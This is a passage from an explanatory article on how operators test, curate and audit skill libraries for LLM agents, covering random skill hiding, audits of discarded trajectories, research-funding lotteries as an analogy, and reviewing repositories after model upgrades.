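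| Qwen3.5-9B | any of the three | 40.5 to 61.7 | no stable repository |

The fourth row is the clearest case of a weak curator with a strong executor. The tests correctly kept the smaller model's unhelpful rules out of the repository, but they could not make it propose the useful skills that the larger model found when it curated for itself. Qwen3.5-9B did better than Qwen3-8B at the household tasks but worse as a curator, which is further evidence that the two abilities differ.

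The best skill from the 27-billion-parameter pair dealt with heating food. The executor often put an object in the microwave, then opened, closed and examined the microwave without heating anything. The skill was an instruction to use the direct heating command, and success on heating tasks rose from 43.8% to 62.5%. Across 140 test tasks of all types, the executor solved 12 only with the skills and 5 only without them. The same formula gives a p of about 0.07, so the overall gain for this pair is plausible but not certain.

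In another run, Shang and Yang flipped 20% of the success and failure labels at random while Qwen3-8B was finding and testing skills for itself. The final success rate was 47.6%, about the same as with correct labels. This is encouraging for operators with unreliable feedback, but a weak judge's mistakes are more likely than random flips to follow a pattern.

That gain is oddly large, however. The executor solved about 30 more of the 420 test episodes than without skills, but it opened a skill in only 28 episodes. Either the skill's short description helped even when the executor didn't open the skill, or part of the gain was chance. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026) warns about the first possibility. If listing the descriptions helps on every task and the skills themselves are useless, comparing runs with and without skills will still make the skills look useful.

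### Skills that help on one task and hurt on another

HDSO tests one skill at a time. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Skills Help*, measured a whole library at once by hiding skills at random. In their main example, GPT-5.1 had 103 skills for the AppWorld benchmark. The researchers made 12 versions of the library, each of which included any given skill with a probability of 40%. The agent attempted the same 15 tasks with every version, for a total of 180 runs. For each skill and task they calculated:

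effect = success rate with the skill − success rate without it

Since chance decided which skills appeared together, the influence of the other skills should even out over enough runs.

One skill required the agent to check that names in a note matched its contacts before requesting money. Its effect was +0.50 on tasks about shared expenses and −0.67 on tasks that needed only one app. The average was −0.03, so an operator who saw only that figure would think the skill did nothing. Another skill, similar to the invented one for invoices, required the agent to read every page of results. This was essential for comparing products but wasted steps when the agent already knew which product to buy. A model rewrote it as two skills, one for each situation.

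The researchers' system, ASSAY, uses these measurements to choose skills for each new task. It finds the eight most similar tasks among the original 15 and hides any skill whose estimated effect on them is below −0.10. On AppWorld's harder tasks, GPT-5.1 succeeded 52.5% of the time without skills, 49.9% with an uncurated library and 66.4% with ASSAY. The researchers also added five templates they had written by hand, so hiding skills explains only part of the improvement. On the easier tasks, the templates added 6.0 points, reorganising the library added 2.0, and hiding skills for each task added 7.5. On a customer-service benchmark, two of the seven models gained nothing.

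The scores for individual skills are much less reliable than these overall results. A typical skill was present in about five of the 12 runs of a task, so changing one of those five results moves its score by 0.2. The researchers estimate that their test would detect a real effect of 0.30 only 38.5% of the time. They also report that the effects of more than 90% of the skills varied by at least 0.40 between tasks, but their appendix shows that practically every skill would vary that much by chance alone. The figure is therefore not evidence that most skills are good for some tasks and bad for others.

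In a further, more convincing experiment, the researchers hid the skills with the best scores instead of the worst. Success fell by 4.7 points, so the scores must contain some real information. With 30 to 50 versions of the library, the test would detect an effect of 0.30 80% to 98% of the time and would take 450 to 750 runs.

Skills that pass individual tests can also do harm together. *Coalition-Aware Skill Reliability for Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports an audit of skills that had each met a success criterion on admission. Together they lowered performance by an average of 1.38 points. A stricter gate accepted 1 of 12 proposals, while the original accepted 6.

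### Reading the rejected pile

All these tests start with a skill a curator has already written. HDSO's ledger lists ideas that the curator proposed and the tests rejected, so it wouldn't contain the monthly statement either, because the curator never proposed it. To find such a lesson, an operator has to give a sample of discarded trajectories to a better reader.

In the invented example of 1,000 trajectories, the weak curator rejected 812, of which 52 held a useful lesson. If a strong model reads 50 of the 812 at random, the chance that its sample includes at least one of those lessons is approximately:

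1 − (1 − 52/812)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.96

For the 36 advanced lessons alone, the chance is about 90%, so a small sample is enough to show that the curator is missing something.

The sample is too small to show how much the curator misses. It would contain about three lessons on average. If the reader found exactly three, a 95% confidence interval for the whole pile would run from about 10 lessons to 134, so the curator's recall could be anywhere from 52% to 94%. Any pattern in the three lessons may be more informative than their number. If all of them come from trajectories with many failed commands, for example, the operator has a specific blind spot to investigate.

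The reader will also make mistakes. The strong curator in the example recognises 90% of lessons but keeps 5% of empty trajectories. In a sample of 50 discards, it would flag about three real lessons and two false ones. An operator should therefore test the lessons an audit recovers before adding them, just like any other candidate.

This kind of audit is fairly cheap. Sol costs five times as much as Luna, so if Luna curates all 1,000 trajectories and Sol rereads 50, the audit raises the cost of reading by about a quarter.

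Random sampling is the safest way to begin, because it makes no assumption about where the blind spot is. The operator could then search more selectively, using ordinary software to pick out discarded successes that took far fewer steps than usual. The monthly statement would be near the top of that list. A reader from another model family, or a person who knows the work, would also help, since Goel and colleagues found that similar models favour each other's answers. There seems to be no published audit of this kind on agents' discarded trajectories, so its practical value is unknown.

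### How other measures compare

An audit is possible only if the discards still exist, and it doesn't help with methods that no executor has tried. The table compares audits with other measures an operator could take.

| Measure | Main cost | What it can correct | Tested on agents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired tests before admission | up to 124 runs per skill in HDSO | false admissions | yes |
| Hiding skills at random | 180 runs or more per executor | skills that hurt on some tasks | yes |
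| Strong model rereads some discards | about 2.5 million tokens for 50 long trajectories | false rejections | no |
| Keeping raw logs | storage and privacy protection | nothing by itself, but later corrections depend on it | yes, mostly for improving tools and agent software |
| Admitting some records at random | many useless entries | any blind spot | no, only in research funding |
| Pooling traces from several models | running more than one model | methods that one model never tries | yes |
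| Testing on the executor that will use the skill | repeated tests for each executor | guidance that suits another model | yes |
| Reviewing the store at each upgrade | tests of the whole repository | outdated guidance | only in part |

SkillOS and EASE showed that training the curator and giving it a profile of its executor also help. However, a trained curator can still overlook the same lesson every time.

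### Keeping the original logs

Keeping raw logs is the cheapest protection against a mistake that nobody has noticed yet. An agent that logs 50 million tokens a day produces roughly 200 megabytes of plain text, which costs little to store. The larger problem is that logs can contain customers' names, passwords and private documents, so an operator may have to delete some logs.

Several experiments suggest that old traces are useful even when summaries exist. *EMHO* (2026) describes a system that revises the software around an agent after reading the agent's past attempts and the history of earlier revisions. Removing either made the results worse. *AT-AT* (2026) tested a system that rewrites an agent's tools. Without past traces, the system did substantially worse in every area except retail, where all the rewritten tools were worse than the originals. Neither system writes skills, but both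 face a similar problem to systems that do, because a score alone doesn't explain why an attempt failed.

Keeping both versions also lets a later model check a summary. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) gives its agents short reports on past attempts and the original traces as separate files, so they can look up a claim without reading everything. In the service that Chalef and colleagues describe, each round of compilation records which traces the model read and which it left out, so a reviewer can tell whether the curator read a trace and didn't use it or never saw it.

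### Admitting some records at random

A curator's fixed preferences don't affect a random draw. Research funders have tried similar draws because they worry about reviewers' biases and the time it takes to rank nearly equal proposals.

The British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) describes a scheme for small research grants that began in 2022. Reviewers check whether each application is good enough, and a lottery allocates the grants among the roughly 60% that pass. Asian or Asian British researchers' share of awards rose from 11% to 17%, but their share of applications also rose, from 13% to 19%, so most of the change probably came from who applied. The Academy has extended the trial to 2028, partly because it doesn't yet know how good the resulting research is.

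A scheme at the Volkswagen Foundation was closer to what an operator would need. Staff shortlisted 80 to 120 applications, and a jury picked the best 15 to 20. All the eligible applications then went into a lottery, including those the jury had picked. A funder can use this design to compare the jury's choices with random choices from the same group. An operator could likewise run the same tests on a curator's selections and a random sample.

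Most funding lotteries would still miss a severe blind spot. As Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026) explain in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, the usual design funds the top-scoring proposals automatically, draws lots among the middle group and rejects the rest without a draw. In real review data, changing one review by one point could change a candidate's chance of selection by more than 0.3. They propose making that chance rise steadily with the score, which removes these jumps but still gives the weakest candidates no chance. If a curator gives every messy trajectory a very low score, the operator needs a lottery that gives every trajectory some minimum chance.

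Holding the lottery before the review avoids this problem. *Lottery before peer review* (2025) reports on a scheme that drew lots first and reviewed only the winners. The number of funded projects from women rose by 23%, and the estimated cost was 68% lower than for conventional review. An operator could similarly have a strong model read a random sample of all trajectories, without a weak curator choosing them first, but the strong model would never read the rest.

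Randomly drawn discards should be tested before they enter the repository. If the operator in the invented example wrote up a random 5% of the discards without testing them, the repository would gain about 41 entries, of which two or three would be useful. The useful share of the whole repository would fall from 79% to 66%. However, HDSO's small screening alone would take 492 runs for 41 candidates.

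Chalef and colleagues describe a less costly way to give uncertain lessons a chance. Their service can admit a skill on the evidence of one verified success, but it ranks the skill lower in searches until more evidence arrives. The weight it uses is:

weight = (k × n/(n + 1) + s) / (k + t)

n is the number of independent successes behind the skill, t is the number of later uses with a verified result, s is how many of those succeeded, and k is a constant that sets how quickly the weight changes. With n = 1 and k = 4, a new skill starts at 0.50. Three successful uses raise it to 0.71, while three failures instead lower it to 0.29. This weighting protects rare lessons that the curator recognised but doesn't recover any that it missed.

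### Pooling traces from several models

Executors try different methods and make different mistakes, so a curator can learn more by reading several models' attempts. Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents*, using workplace tasks such as editing spreadsheets and querying databases. Skills based on several models' traces reached 73.1% accuracy across different executors, compared with 36.0% to 59.4% for skills based on one model's traces. Among single models, the weaker ones were often better sources. The researchers suggest that imperfect attempts are more instructive, which fits the earlier findings about guidance drawn from a weaker agent's mistakes.

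More varied experience did not help every system. In a separate comparison on documents, spreadsheets and presentations, the researchers let five systems revise skills after either one training task or five. After five tasks, one system scored 18.0 points higher on new tasks than it had with the original skills, while another scored 3.9 points lower. After only one task, that second system had lost 2.7 points on new tasks but gained 14.9 on the task it trained on, so an operator who tested the skills only on familiar tasks would have wrongly concluded that they had improved overall.

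Skills can also become too specialised for one job. A PDF skill that the researchers had adapted to project managers' work lowered scores on data scientists' tasks, and vice versa, with losses of 4.8 to 7.5 points. Pooling trajectories makes it more likely that at least one contains the monthly statement, but if a single curator reads the whole pool and tends to reject messy work, it may reject that trajectory whichever model produced it.

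### Testing on the right executor

Because WikiSkill tested its spreadsheet skills on a smaller model, it accepted skills that later harmed Gemini's performance. HDSO avoids this by testing every skill on the model that will use it. Skills can still transfer between models. The repository that Qwen3.6-27B built for itself raised Qwen3-8B's success rate from 40.5% to 46.2%, even though the larger model had failed to curate for the smaller one directly. It therefore makes sense to judge a borrowed skill by its results on the new model rather than by its source.

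The test also has to present the skill the same way the finished system does. Qwen3-8B gained 6.9 points from its own skills when it was given short descriptions and could open the ones it chose. When Shang and Yang put the whole repository into its instructions, it gained only 1.6 points.

A change of model during a test can spoil the result. In *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps*, when the model changed partway through, but only for the runs with the skill, useless skills passed as much as 17.4% of the time instead of the intended 5%. An operator who uses a model over the internet should therefore do the runs with and without the skill at the same time and on the same version of the model.

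### Reviewing the repository at each upgrade

These tests are worth repeating when the executor is upgraded, since the new model will not need some skills and will be held back by others. *Not All Skills Help* retires skills whose average effect is close to zero, but *Beyond Gain* (2026) points out that a skill can have no effect for two opposite reasons: the model may no longer need it, or may still fail the task even with it. Deleting the skill is reasonable in the first case, but in the second it may remove the only guidance on a task that remains unsolved.

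*Beyond Gain* separates these cases by looking at both success rates and not just the difference between them:

| Success without the skill | Success with the skill | Likely meaning | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least 70% | at least 70% | the model no longer needs the skill | retire it |
| below 40% | at least 70% | the skill works | keep it |
| below 40% | below 40% | the task remains unsolved | look for a better skill |
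| at least 70% | below 40% | the skill does harm | remove or rewrite it |

Skills with results between these thresholds need more runs or a closer look. The operator should also archive retired skills instead of deleting them, in case the test was wrong.

If the logs still exist, the new model can then reread them and write a fresh set of lessons. GPT-5.4's lessons about visual puzzles stayed reliable when it wrote them from all the solutions at once. This is a reason to occasionally rebuild a repository from the logs instead of only editing it. The operator can test the old and new versions on the same tasks and keep the better one.

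The operator can withhold the repository on a small random share of tasks to see what the new executor does on its own, since old logs can't show this. If skills normally raise the success rate by 10 points, withholding them on 50 of 1,000 tasks means about five fewer successes. The operator gets an up-to-date baseline and 50 trajectories in which the executor chose its own methods. After an upgrade to Gemini, for example, those trajectories might contain the complete spreadsheet scripts that the old skills discouraged.
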